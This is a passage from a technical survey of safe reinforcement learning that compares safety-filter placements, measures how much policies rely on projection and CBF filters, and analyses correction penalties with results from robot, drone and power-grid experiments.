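In the same paper, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among round obstacles. All methods learned the task, and differentiating through the filter helped only slightly. Emam and colleagues attribute the small benefit to the obstacles' round shape, which makes the filter's corrections change smoothly.

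These results are consistent with the failed TD3 runs. SAC samples its actions, so when the mean action lies outside the safe set, it can still receive a gradient from samples that land inside. TD3's policy is deterministic, so it receives only the gradient that passes through the projection at a single action.

### Choosing a placement

Treating the filter as part of the environment is the better default. The learning algorithm stays unchanged, and the filter can be a black box, such as a simulation that switches to a backup controller. The case for this approach is strongest for A2C and PPO with state-value critics, where differentiating through the filter can't improve the gradient, and for deterministic policies whose filter is often active. It also suits projects with limited computing time.

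Treating the filter as part of the policy requires a filter that the training software can differentiate and whose constraints it can rebuild for every stored state. If those constraints depend on obstacle positions or a battery's charge, the replay buffer must store that information. The extra work is most likely to be worthwhile when the algorithm's critic evaluates actions, the policy is stochastic, and the filter's corrections change abruptly from one state to the next. It is also more likely to be worthwhile when actions have several components, because projection then leaves more of the gradient intact.

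Neither approach prepares a policy well for constraints that change after training. Emam and colleagues tested their wheeled robot in 200 new obstacle layouts. It reached the goal in 17 per cent of them after training with gradients through the filter and in 21 per cent after training without those gradients. For a simulated drone, the figures were 52 and 34 per cent. The critics had learned low values around the old obstacles, so Emam and colleagues trained another critic on the same safe data but estimated later rewards as if no filter would intervene. With this critic, the success rate in the new layouts was 63 per cent for the robot and 69 per cent for the drone.

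## Does the policy learn the constraint or rely on the filter?

If the filter caps a car's acceleration at 0.14, the car drives identically whether its policy proposes 0.14 or 0.80. An engineer therefore has to inspect the policy's raw actions or run it without the filter to tell whether it has learned the constraint or relies on the filter.

### Measuring reliance

With the filter on, researchers can measure the intervention rate and the correction size. Krasowski and colleagues define the *intervention rate* for projection as the share of steps in an episode in which the filter alters the action. The correction size is the average distance between the raw and the executed action. Running the trained policy without its filter shows how often it violates the constraints and what return it earns.

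The intervention rate treats a correction of 0.001 like a correction of 1. It also depends on how permissive the filter is.

A low intervention rate doesn't make it safe to remove the filter. Suppose a policy needs a correction in 1 per cent of steps, independently of one another. In an episode of 250 steps, it has a 92 per cent chance of needing at least one. Without the filter, a single uncorrected action may take the machine into a state it never visited during training, where the policy's next proposal could be worse.

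The return without the filter can also be misleading, because a policy may get a higher return by violating the constraint. This return is informative only alongside the number of violations.

### Why the mean drifts outwards

Because of action aliasing, reliance costs a deterministic policy nothing. A policy that explores at random even has a reason to prefer it.

Suppose the reward equals the executed action, the upper limit is 1, and the policy draws raw actions from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 0.2. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to $m$ is the probability that a draw falls below the limit:

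$$\frac{d}{dm}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(a,1)\big] = P(a<1) = F\!\left(\frac{1-m}{0.2}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Mean $m$ | Gradient | Intervention rate | Average correction size | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 16% | 0.02 | 0.783 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.08 | 0.920 |
| 1.2 | 0.16 | 84% | 0.22 | 0.983 |
| 1.4 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.40 | 0.998 |
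| 1.6 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.60 | 0.9999 |

The gradient is positive at every mean, so the mean keeps increasing. A draw of 0.9 loses 0.1 of reward, while a draw of 1.5 loses nothing because the filter reduces it to 1. Moving the mean past the limit therefore lets the policy rely on the filter to cancel its noise.

The drift slows but never reverses. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.01, the mean takes about 70 updates to move from 1 to 1.2, about 360 more to reach 1.4, and another 4,600 to reach 1.6. The last 4,600 updates raise the expected reward by less than 0.002 but increase the average correction by half.

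This can slow later learning even if the filter works perfectly. If the task changes so that smaller actions earn more, the gradient keeps its size but reverses sign. Moving the policy's mean back from 1.6 to 1.4 then takes another 4,600 updates.

A policy that also learns its standard deviation can increase its reward by becoming less random. At $m = 1$, the gradient with respect to the standard deviation is about $-0.40$, nearly as strong as the gradient with respect to the mean. Such a policy usually shifts its mean and reduces its standard deviation together, so its mean drifts less far than it would with a fixed standard deviation. An entropy bonus discourages the reduction in standard deviation.

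The drift occurs only where the best action for the task would violate the constraint. If the best action were 0.5, the mean would settle near 0.5, and the filter would rarely intervene.

### Filtering in training or only at deployment

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested both arrangements on a simulated quadrotor. The drone had to follow a figure-eight path for five seconds, and a predictive safety filter limited its position, speed and tilt. The position limits were 5 per cent tighter than the path, so perfect tracking would have violated them. The highest possible return was 250.

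They trained each version with PPO five times and tested it from 100 starting states. The unfiltered agents trained without the filter, some with a penalty for each constraint violation. The filtered agents trained with it, started every episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan, and received a penalty proportional to the square of the filter's correction. The returns below exclude all penalties. The last column shows how abruptly the commands changed when the filter was active.

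| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Change in commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Unfiltered, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

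With the filter in place, the best filtered agent earned 7 per cent more reward than the plain unfiltered one, but only 2 per cent more than the best unfiltered agent with a violation penalty. The pattern was similar in flights with a real drone, where the best filtered agent earned 316 out of a possible 375, the plain unfiltered agent 264, and an unfiltered agent with a violation penalty 312. The agents differed much more during training in simulation, when the unfiltered ones violated the constraints in 67 to 83 per cent of steps and the filtered ones in about 0.2 per cent. The filtered agents' few violations occurred because the filter used softened constraints.

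Agents trained without the filter tracked the path better when it was removed, while those trained with it did worse. The reward of the filtered agent with the weakest penalty fell from 212.6 to 11.2, which is what a drone would get by staying about 1.25 metres from its target throughout. Its policy depended on the filter for the task as well as for safety. Every filtered agent in this comparison was trained with some penalty, so one trained with no penalty might depend on the filter even more.

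A penalty of 10 restored the average return without the filter, but the standard deviation rose from 14 with the filter to 50 without it, so some flights still went badly. Larger penalties reduced the number of constraint violations without the filter, but even a penalty of 100 did not eliminate them. The tracking reward always drew the drone towards a path outside its limits, which probably explains why violations persisted.

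Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay in place even after training with a penalty.

### Reliance across algorithms

In Krasowski and colleagues' 2022 benchmark, reliance on the filter varied between algorithms and types of filter. The table gives intervention rates for trained policies on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover at a fixed point despite disturbances. The penalty was a constant amount deducted from the reward whenever the filter intervened. DQN and one version of PPO chose from a fixed list of actions, while the other algorithms chose from a continuous range.

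| Algorithm | Projection | Projection with constant penalty | Random safe replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 47% | 44% | 23% |
| TD3 | 26% | 26% | 12% |
| SAC | 52% | 49% | 5% |
| PPO, discrete | 46% | 2% | 2% |
| DQN | 12% | 0% | 0% |

The constant penalty nearly eliminated interventions for the two discrete algorithms but barely affected the continuous ones. One likely reason is that every unsafe raw action receives the same penalty, so the penalty has no gradient among unsafe actions to move a continuous policy back towards the safe set.

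In this task, policies that relied more on the filter also performed worse. DQN with the penalty needed no interventions and earned one of the highest rewards in the benchmark, so hovering well didn't require pushing against the constraints. The frequent corrections of the other policies seem to reflect failed learning, as when projection removes the gradient that would lead back inside the constraints, more than the outward drift in the example. On the benchmark's other task, balancing a pendulum, the filter changed at most 3 per cent of actions under projection without a penalty.

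Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one led to less reliance on the filter than projection did, even without a penalty. The one-dimensional example suggests this is because random replacement, unlike projection, lowers the reward for unsafe proposals. Suppose the safe actions run from 0 to 1 and the filter replaces any larger action with a random one from this range. An unsafe proposal then earns 0.5 on average, instead of 1 under projection, and the best mean for the policy is about 0.85, safely below the limit.

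Projection can also make further interventions more likely. Krasowski and colleagues observed that executing an action on the boundary often left a relatively small set of safe actions at the next step. If the policy proposed several unsafe actions in a row, the set quickly became very small.

### Policies trained to work without a filter

Some robots can't easily run a filter after training. A humanoid robot has little computing time per step, and noisy estimates of its state make a filter less dependable. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore used a CBF filter only during training and added a safety term to the reward:

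$$r_{\text{safe}} = \min\big(\nabla h^\top a + \alpha h,\ 0\big) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-\bar a\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1.$$

The first part measures how much the raw action $a$ violates the CBF condition. The second part falls from 0 towards $-1$ as the filter's correction grows. Both are zero when the filter leaves the action unchanged. If the robot moves straight towards an obstacle and exceeds the permitted speed by 0.4, with $\sigma = 0.5$, the two parts are $-0.40$ and about $-0.47$. The safety term had a weight of 100 in the navigation task, so this action would reduce the reward by about 87 points, compared with the 20 points earned by a step at full speed towards the goal.

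In that task, the agent set its velocity in a two-dimensional world and had to reach a goal without touching walls or obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained four versions with PPO and tested them in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
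| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the agent that had trained with only the filter did worse than the agent that had never had one. The filter had prevented the first agent from learning what happens after an unsafe action, whereas the unfiltered agent had collided and been penalized for it.

The safety reward seems to have taught the policy the constraint. Adding the filter to training raised the success rate in tests without a filter by only 0.8 percentage points, less than the sampling error for 1,000 layouts. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. It may also have made the policy more robust. With random disturbances to the motion, the agent trained with both the reward and the filter succeeded in 91.7 per cent of layouts without a filter, compared with 87.6 per cent for the agent trained with the reward alone.

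Removing the filter from even the best of these policies raised its failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with both methods and ran it without a filter. The robot changed its speed to avoid obstacles even when a command steered it towards them. It also climbed steps 0.3 metres high, while a policy trained without the safety methods stumbled on them. These were demonstrations, so they don't provide a failure rate.

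### The same test with several robots

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports a more extreme case of reliance on the filter. In its hardest simulated task, three robots controlled their own acceleration and crossed an arena with four obstacles. A CBF filter that coordinated all three prevented collisions during training. When SAC agents trained this way ran without the filter, every robot reached its goal, but 98.3 per cent of the 300 test episodes included a collision.

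Gadipudi and colleagues also trained SAC agents with the filter and the CBF-RL reward. Without the filter, single robots collided in at most 4 per cent of episodes, but teams that controlled their acceleration collided in 23 to 67 per cent. The teams with four obstacles also reached few of their goals. They attribute this to the reward, which penalises approaching any constraint, because every route through a crowded crossing approaches one. Yang and colleagues used PPO, so the change of algorithm may also have contributed.

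The paper identifies two causes of reliance on the filter. One is action aliasing, in which the filter hides the consequences of unsafe proposals, so SAC's critic can overvalue them. The other is missing data, since a filter that prevents near-collisions also keeps the policy from learning what to do in those states.

To address aliasing, Gadipudi and colleagues switched from SAC to implicit Q-learning. This method trains the critic only on executed actions and trains the policy to imitate them, giving more weight to those that turned out well. The collision rate fell from 98.3 to 8.0 per cent.

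To supply the missing data, they generated artificial states in which robots were close to obstacles, walls or each other. For each state, they used the filter to correct the action of a simple goal-seeking controller, then trained the policy to copy the corrected action. With this step added, the policies had no collisions in 300 episodes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent. In an unfamiliar setting with 16 robots and two obstacles, the step reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 100 per cent to 7 per cent for implicit Q-learning and 13 per cent for SAC.

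In the original task, a policy that only imitated the filtered controller, with no reinforcement learning, also avoided all collisions. It reached 93.2 per cent of its goals, compared with 93.4 per cent for the full method. In this task, the policies therefore learned the constraint mainly from examples of the filter's behaviour rather than from trial and error behind the filter.

A policy can stay safe without copying the filter exactly. For robots that control their velocity directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that if the policy violates the CBF condition by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state it visits, then $h$ never falls below $-\varepsilon/\alpha$. The result assumes that the robot starts in the safe set and that the time steps are short enough. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and a robot exceeds the allowed speed toward a wall by at most 0.1, it crosses the filter's boundary by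 at most 0.1, however long it runs, so a safety margin wider than 0.1 prevents a collision.

On real Crazyflie drones without a filter, all drones reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

### Does the policy need to know the constraint?

Oh and colleagues argue that the policy doesn't need to learn the constraint, because their theorem on perfect filters also covers a policy that has no information about its filter. On this view, the filter should enforce safety, and teaching the policy the constraint only complicates its task.

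The robot contests in *Turning Safety into Competence* support this in practice. Two four-legged robots each tried to be first to reach the other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The policies were trained without a penalty for corrections and achieved higher win rates than eight other safe learning methods. However, they kept their filters during matches, so the results don't show how they would behave without filters.

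An older objection is that a policy unaware of its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's repeated overrides may make the machine oscillate. This is mainly a problem when the policy trained without the filter. In the quadrotor experiments, commands changed most abruptly when the filter was added only at deployment to an agent trained without any penalty. Training with the filter exposes the agent to the oscillation, and penalizing jerky motion in the reward gives the agent a reason to avoid it. Walter and colleagues add that a filter introduced only at deployment can make a policy fail completely. For example, the filter might block the only route the policy knows, when training with the filter could have taught the policy a safe detour.

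Relying on the filter doesn't make the machine less safe if the filter is always present and correct, but reliance matters when either condition fails. An operator may have to switch the filter off because it takes too long to compute. In the multi-robot experiments, the filter took 16.9 milliseconds to coordinate 20 robots, a third of the time available per step, and needed the state and proposed action of every robot. The learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot and used only local observations.

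The filter may also fail to find an action. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, small numerical errors sometimes made the projection infeasible, so the software needed a stored solution or a fallback controller. A policy that needs correction in half its steps is much more exposed to such failures than one that rarely needs it.

Learning the constraint from a filter protects against filter errors that arise after training, but it can't correct errors present during training unless the reward also penalises real violations. Suppose the true limit is 1, and one policy proposes 1.4 while another has learned to propose 1. If a sensor fault after training makes the filter allow actions up to 1.2, the first policy executes 1.2 and violates the constraint, while the second still executes 1. If the filter had already allowed 1.2 during training, the second policy would have learned that limit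 instead, and both would execute 1.2.

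## Does penalising the filter's corrections teach the policy the constraint?

A policy can rely on its filter because corrections carry no penalty. If the limit is 1, penalising the correction makes a raw action of 2 worse than 1.1 and 1.1 worse than 1, so training favours a policy that proposes the safe action itself. The designer can put this penalty in the reward, in the policy update or in a second critic.

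### Where the penalty goes

If the filter counts as part of the environment, the designer can subtract the squared size of the correction from the reward:

$$r_\kappa(s,a) = r(s,\bar a) - \kappa\,\|a-\bar a\|^2, \qquad \bar a = \Phi(s,a).$$

The weight $\kappa$ sets how heavily each correction is penalised. The learning algorithm stays the same, and the critic learns the penalty together with the task. Unlike the constant penalty in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, this penalty has a nonzero gradient among unsafe actions.

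Markgraf and colleagues trace reward penalties to several earlier works, including a 2021 paper on predictive safety filters by Wabersich and Zeilinger and Wang's *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (2022). Wang placed a CBF filter behind an agent that drives on a motorway, and the filter sent the agent an extra reward term to speed up learning. The agent caused no accidents during training and reached its goal as often as an agent without the filter, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra reward.

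A reward penalty doesn't solve the problem for a deterministic policy that has the filter as its last stage. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, so it can't distinguish a raw action of 1.1 from one of 2. Even if it could, the Jacobian would remove the slope along the normal. Designers therefore add a loss directly to the policy update:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a\Phi(s,a)\,\nabla_{\bar a}Q(s,\bar a) \;-\; \kappa\,\nabla_\theta\|\mu_\theta(s)-\Phi(s,\mu_\theta(s))\|^2\Big].$$

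Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, used this form. An older variant penalises the constraint violation instead of the distance to the executed action. Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar (2018), in *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DDPG agents to distribute ambulances among base stations and bikes among docking stations. If $a_k$ is the share of the fleet at station $k$, and region $G_j$ must receive a share between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the violation is

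$$\nu(a) = \Big|1-\sum_k a_k\Big| + \sum_j \max\Big(0,\ l_j-\sum_{k\in G_j}a_k\Big) + \sum_j \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{k\in G_j}a_k-u_j\Big).$$

The policy update subtracts $\kappa$ times the gradient of $\nu$, and a quadratic program still projects the raw allocation before execution. The update uses the critic's gradient at the raw allocation, although the critic learns only from executed allocations. Bhatia and colleagues call the method theoretically ad hoc for that reason. The same mixture of raw and executed actions failed badly on several tasks in Kasaura and colleagues' benchmark.

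Markgraf and colleagues proposed a third form, the *penalty critic*. It is a second network that takes the raw action as input and estimates the discounted sum of all future penalties:

$$Q_{\text{pen}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\kappa\,\|a_{t+k}-\bar a_{t+k}\|^2 \;\Big|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big].$$

The policy gradient then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\big(\nabla_a\Phi(s,a)\,\nabla_{\bar a}Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_a Q_{\text{pen}}(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

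The task critic's gradient reaches the policy through the filter's Jacobian, which blocks the component normal to the constraint boundary. The penalty critic's gradient bypasses the Jacobian, so the penalty can still act in that direction.

### What pulls the action back

In the half-space example with the best action inside the safe set, the policy got stuck at the raw action $(2,1)$, which projects to $(1.4,0.2)$. The gradient of the squared correction does not vanish there. For any convex safe set it is

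$$\nabla_a\|a-\bar a\|^2 = 2(a-\bar a).$$

When the raw action changes, the executed action also moves, but only along the boundary, which to first order doesn't affect the distance between them. With $\kappa=1$, the added loss contributes $-2\,(0.6,0.8) = (-1.2,-1.6)$ to the gradient, and this term points straight at the boundary. The penalty also works at a corner, where the filter's Jacobian is zero.

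This pull weakens as the raw action approaches the boundary. With a step size of 0.1, each update removes a fifth of the remaining distance. The raw action is still 0.11 outside after ten updates and 0.01 outside after twenty, and it never crosses the boundary.

This explains an apparent disagreement between two papers. Chen and colleagues write that the loss directs updates towards the interior of the safe set, while Markgraf and colleagues write that it can push actions only to the boundary. The loss does pull actions inwards, but the pull weakens to zero at the boundary. In practice, an update from another state may carry the action across the boundary. The filter's Jacobian is then the identity, and the critic's full slope leads the policy to the best action. Bhatia and colleagues' violation cost has a constant slope outside a flat boundary, so a fixed step size can overshoot into the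 safe set.

In a one-step problem, an exact critic of the penalised reward would have the same weakness as the added loss. A learned critic is usually smoother. If it averages the penalty over half a unit on either side, a weight of 1 still produces a slope of 0.25 at the boundary, which pushes the action inside. Markgraf and colleagues illustrated this difference by optimising a raw action in a single state for 50 steps. The added loss moved the action only to the boundary, while the penalty critic moved it into the interior.

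### Corrections at later steps

Whether the filter has to correct an action also depends on earlier actions. Suppose the car is at distance 2 with speed 1.5, and its policy will propose $-0.8$ at the next step. If the car now accelerates at 0.14, the largest safe value, only full braking will be safe at the next step, so the filter will change $-0.8$ to $-1$, a correction of 0.2. If the car keeps its speed instead, the largest safe value at the next step will be about $-0.81$, and the filter will barely change the proposed action. With $\kappa=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, accelerating now therefore adds about $0.9\times0.2^2=0.036$ in discounted penalties.

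A critic that sums penalties over time can learn this difference. It pushes the policy away from 0.14, although 0.14 itself needs no correction. The added loss is zero for both choices at the first step, and at the second step it only trains the policy to brake harder.

Looking ahead in this way helps if the best behaviour stays clear of the boundary. But the car's fastest safe drive runs along the boundary, so the critic discourages the best action until the policy has learned to brake fully by itself.

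### When the policy becomes too cautious

The earlier one-dimensional example, with a reward equal to the executed action, a limit of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, shows how the weight affects a policy that explores. With a squared penalty in the reward, the gradient with respect to the mean is

$$P(a<1) - 2\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,a-1)\big].$$

The first term is the reward gained by moving outwards, and the second is the extra penalty. The mean settles where they are equal.

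| Weight | Mean | Intervention rate | Average executed action with noise | Executed action without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 71% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 3.1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 29% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 6% | 0.68 | 0.68 |

A penalty weight of 1 stops the mean's outward drift but leaves it outside the limit, so the filter still corrects the action in most steps. A weight of 10 moves the mean 0.11 inside the limit, which leaves a margin against the noise. If an engineer turns off the noise after training, the margin remains, so the machine executes 0.89 when it could safely execute 1. At a weight of 100, the policy loses about a third of the reward and the filter still makes some corrections.

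The margin depends on the weight and the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.02, a weight of 10 leaves the mean at 1.01, just outside the limit. A fixed weight that keeps a policy's mean inside the limit early in training may therefore fail to do so once the policy has become less random.

For stochastic policies, Markgraf and colleagues apply the added loss only to the mean, so the noise around it is not penalised. In the example, the mean then stays slightly outside the constraint at every weight. At a weight of 10, it settles at 1.02 instead of 0.89.

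A deterministic policy needs no margin against noise. In a one-step problem, its penalised return rises until the raw action reaches 1 and falls beyond it, so the best raw action is exactly 1 for any positive penalty weight. The result extends to many steps if the policy can represent the best safe action in every state. A policy that proposes those actions earns the best return possible behind the filter and incurs no penalty, so no other policy can score higher. For the car, a policy that brakes by itself therefore scores higher than one that always proposes full throttle.

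For a sufficiently flexible deterministic policy, the added loss and the reward penalty have the same optimum, because the best safe policy needs no corrections. Markgraf and colleagues argue instead that the two lead to different optimal value functions, because the added loss ignores later corrections. The two do assign different values to a policy that still needs corrections.

Real networks are less flexible. The car's policy $a=\theta d$ has only one parameter. At speed 1.5, full throttle is safe at distance 3, but the acceleration limit at distance 2 is 0.14. With the filter, $\theta=1/3$ produces the right executed action at both distances. A heavy penalty on corrections pushes $\theta$ towards 0.07, which avoids the correction at distance 2 but gives an acceleration of only 0.21 at distance 3.

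A smooth critic can also make the policy too cautious. In the one-dimensional example, if the penalty critic smooths the penalty over half a unit on either side of the limit, a weight of 10 makes a deterministic policy settle at 0.82.

### Early experiments with the added loss

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested their method on two simulated energy problems, with a weight of 10 in both. In the first, an agent set the water temperature of a heating system in a 600-square-metre space. It had to keep the room between 21.9 and 25.5 °C during occupied hours while using as little heat as possible. A linear model predicted the room temperature three hours ahead, which turned the comfort range into linear constraints on a plan of twelve actions. The policy first imitated a conventional controller and then trained with PPO on three months of winter weather.

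Over five runs, the trained policy used on average 4 per cent less heat than the best earlier learning agent. It kept the room near the lower comfort limit, and violations occurred only on cold mornings when full heating was not enough. A version that projected its actions but passed no gradient through the projection used 8 per cent more heat than the full method. This gap is only slightly larger than the spread between runs. The comparison also tests the effect of the projection's Jacobian, so it provides no direct evidence about the added loss.

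In the second problem, a deterministic policy controlled 21 solar installations on a model of a distribution grid, once per second for a week. It had to waste as little solar power as possible while keeping every voltage within 5 per cent of its nominal value. The filter used a linear grid model with a known error bound. The policy never violated a voltage limit in 604,800 steps, although its network started with random parameters. A standard control rule violated the limits 22 per cent of the time. After one day of learning, the policy was almost as good as the best solution under the same linear model.

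These tasks suit the added loss because the best safe action usually lies on the boundary of the safe set. Heating should be as low as comfort allows, and solar output as high as the grid allows. The loss then only has to bring the raw action to the boundary. But Chen and colleagues recommend the loss mainly for cases where the designer can't tell in advance whether the best action lies on the boundary or inside the safe set. Neither experiment tests such a case in isolation.

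### Four tasks and four weights

Markgraf and colleagues compared all three forms on the pendulum, quadrotor, navigation and energy tasks from their study of filter placement, using fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows TD3's average returns; values closer to zero are better. The filter is part of the environment in the rows with a reward penalty and part of the policy in the others.

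| Task | Form of penalty | None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Reward penalty | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
| | Added loss | −10.5 | −8.1 | −8.8 | −8.3 | −8.5 |
| | Penalty critic | −10.5 | −8.7 | −7.6 | −9.6 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | Reward penalty | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| | Added loss | −66.3 | −66.9 | −59.1 | −50.0 | −49.3 |
| | Penalty critic | −66.3 | −62.5 | −53.5 | −54.2 | −44.3 |
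| Navigation | Reward penalty | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
| | Added loss | −51.3 | −26.3 | −26.1 | −28.2 | −28.9 |
| | Penalty critic | −51.3 | −31.7 | −31.0 | −36.1 | −42.0 |
| Energy | Reward penalty | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |
| | Added loss | −26.5 | −21.6 | −15.6 | −13.6 | −18.4 |
| | Penalty critic | −26.5 | −14.6 | −12.7 | −14.4 | −12.6 |

With the filter in the policy, the added loss and the penalty critic improved the return in every case except the added loss at weight 0.1 on the quadrotor. They also largely eliminated the convergence failures. At a weight of 2, the added loss reduced the standard deviation on the quadrotor from 16.8 to 5.7, and the penalty critic reduced it on the energy task from 19.3 to 5.1.

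The added loss did better than the penalty critic at every weight on the navigation task, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. The penalty critic achieved the better result on the other three tasks, where safety and performance are more closely aligned. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this advantage to the penalty critic's ability to reach actions inside the safe set.

The reward penalty clearly helped TD3 only on the quadrotor. A similar penalty had revived every stalled run in the cart-pole experiments with a Koopman model, but TD3 with the filter in the environment had no stalled runs to fix. On the pendulum, its trained policy already needed almost no corrections without a penalty, so the penalty had little to improve.

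The energy task shows excess caution most clearly. With a reward penalty weighted at 1 or 2, the policy learned to avoid the filter's corrections, which fell from about 17 per episode to zero. But it performed the task worse, with the return falling from −16.1 to −23.1 at weight 1 and −20.9 at weight 2.

A policy can earn a better return without learning the constraint. On the quadrotor at a weight of 2, the added loss raised the return from −66.3 to −49.3, but the filter still corrected 193 actions per episode, down from almost 200. It corrected 135 with the penalty critic and 46 with the reward penalty. Many of the corrections under the added loss may have been tiny, since this loss leaves raw actions just outside the boundary, but the counts don't measure their size.

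Markgraf and colleagues conclude that, for TD3, at least one of the two methods with the filter in the policy always matched or outperformed the reward penalty. Their main comparison uses the best of the four weights for each method and task. This favours methods whose results depend strongly on the weight, because it leaves out the search a designer would need to do to find the best one.

The results for A2C depend even more on the task. Its critic estimates only the value of a state, so in theory the reward penalty and the penalty critic produce the same updates. The two methods' returns were identical on three tasks and similar on the energy task. For the added loss on the energy task, Markgraf and colleagues list the same figures for A2C as for TD3, probably by mistake, so the table omits them.

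| Task | Form of penalty | None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Reward penalty | −177.1 | −32.9 | −24.6 | −114.2 | −156.4 |
| | Added loss | −177.1 | −7.6 | −7.5 | −8.0 | −7.1 |
| Quadrotor | Reward penalty | −66.1 | −50.5 | −52.8 | −50.3 | −51.5 |
| | Added loss | −66.1 | −67.6 | −58.6 | −62.9 | −63.8 |
| Navigation | Reward penalty | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −50.2 | −56.1 |
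| | Added loss | −19.5 | −24.8 | −35.6 | −38.6 | −40.7 |
| Energy | Reward penalty | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |

On the pendulum, the added loss at every weight turned a failed policy into one that outperformed unpenalised TD3. The reward penalty also helped at low weights, but much of the benefit disappeared at higher ones.

On the navigation task, every penalty made A2C perform worse. Markgraf and colleagues call the decline slight, but that is true only at a weight of 0.1. Heavier reward penalties also raised the number of filter corrections, from 57 per episode without a penalty to 97 at a weight of 0.5 and 100 at weights of 1 and 2. A squared penalty discourages large corrections much more than frequent small ones, since 100 corrections of 0.01 are penalised as much as one of 0.1. The policy may therefore have replaced a few large corrections with many small ones, but the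 lower returns show that it did not learn a good route around the obstacles.

These experiments kept the filter on during testing, so they don't show whether the penalised policies would be safe without it. In drone experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that even a very heavy penalty did not eliminate violations when they removed the filter.

### Setting the weight

The best penalty weight varies by task and method, and its value means little unless the scale of the actions is known. Markgraf and colleagues used weights up to 2, while Bhatia and colleagues chose 1,000 for ambulances and 100,000 for bikes. The actions in Bhatia's tasks were fractions of a fleet, so even a serious violation was a small number. Measuring the same action in units ten times smaller makes the squared correction a hundred times larger, so the weight must be a hundred times smaller to have the same effect.

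The weight also affects how well a penalty critic learns. Markgraf and colleagues found that only the higher weights led to stable learning and fewer corrections on the quadrotor, but a low weight worked best on the navigation task.

An alternative is to adjust the weight during training. Chen and colleagues cite work on power grids that treats the weight of a constraint-violation penalty as a *dual variable*, a price that the algorithm learns together with the policy. Applied to corrections, the update could be

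$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \kappa + \eta\,(c - c_{\text{target}})\big),$$

where $c$ is the recent average squared correction, $c_{\text{target}}$ is the amount the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while corrections are too large and falls when they are smaller than necessary. In the one-dimensional example, a target of 0.01 leads to a weight of about 7.2 and a mean of 0.92.

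The designer then chooses how much correction to tolerate, which is easier to interpret than a weight. A target of zero would not work for a policy with normally distributed noise, because some sampled actions will always exceed the limit. The weight would keep growing and push the mean further from the best safe action.

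## Can other mappings or update rules keep the gradient that projection loses?

A penalty on corrections makes up for some of the gradient that projection loses, but it doesn't change how raw actions map to executed actions. Designers can instead choose a mapping that gives every raw action its own executed action, or keep the projection for execution and change the policy's update rule.

### Rescaling along a ray

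In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) wanted to control a power grid's frequency without solving an optimisation problem at every step. Their policy network outputs a point $v$ in a cube whose sides run from $-1$ to $1$, and a formula called the *gauge map* moves that point into the safe action set.

The formula relies on the gauge function, which is the factor by which a set $\mathcal Q$ must grow or shrink for its boundary to pass through $v$. For a polytope with constraints $w_i^\top u \le b_i$ that contains zero in its interior, it is

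$$\gamma_{\mathcal Q}(v) = \max_i \frac{w_i^\top v}{b_i}.$$

If $c$ is a known action in the interior of the safe set, and $\mathcal Q$ is the safe set shifted so that $c$ lies at zero, the executed action is

$$\bar a = c + \frac{\|v\|_\infty}{\gamma_{\mathcal Q}(v)}\,v.$$

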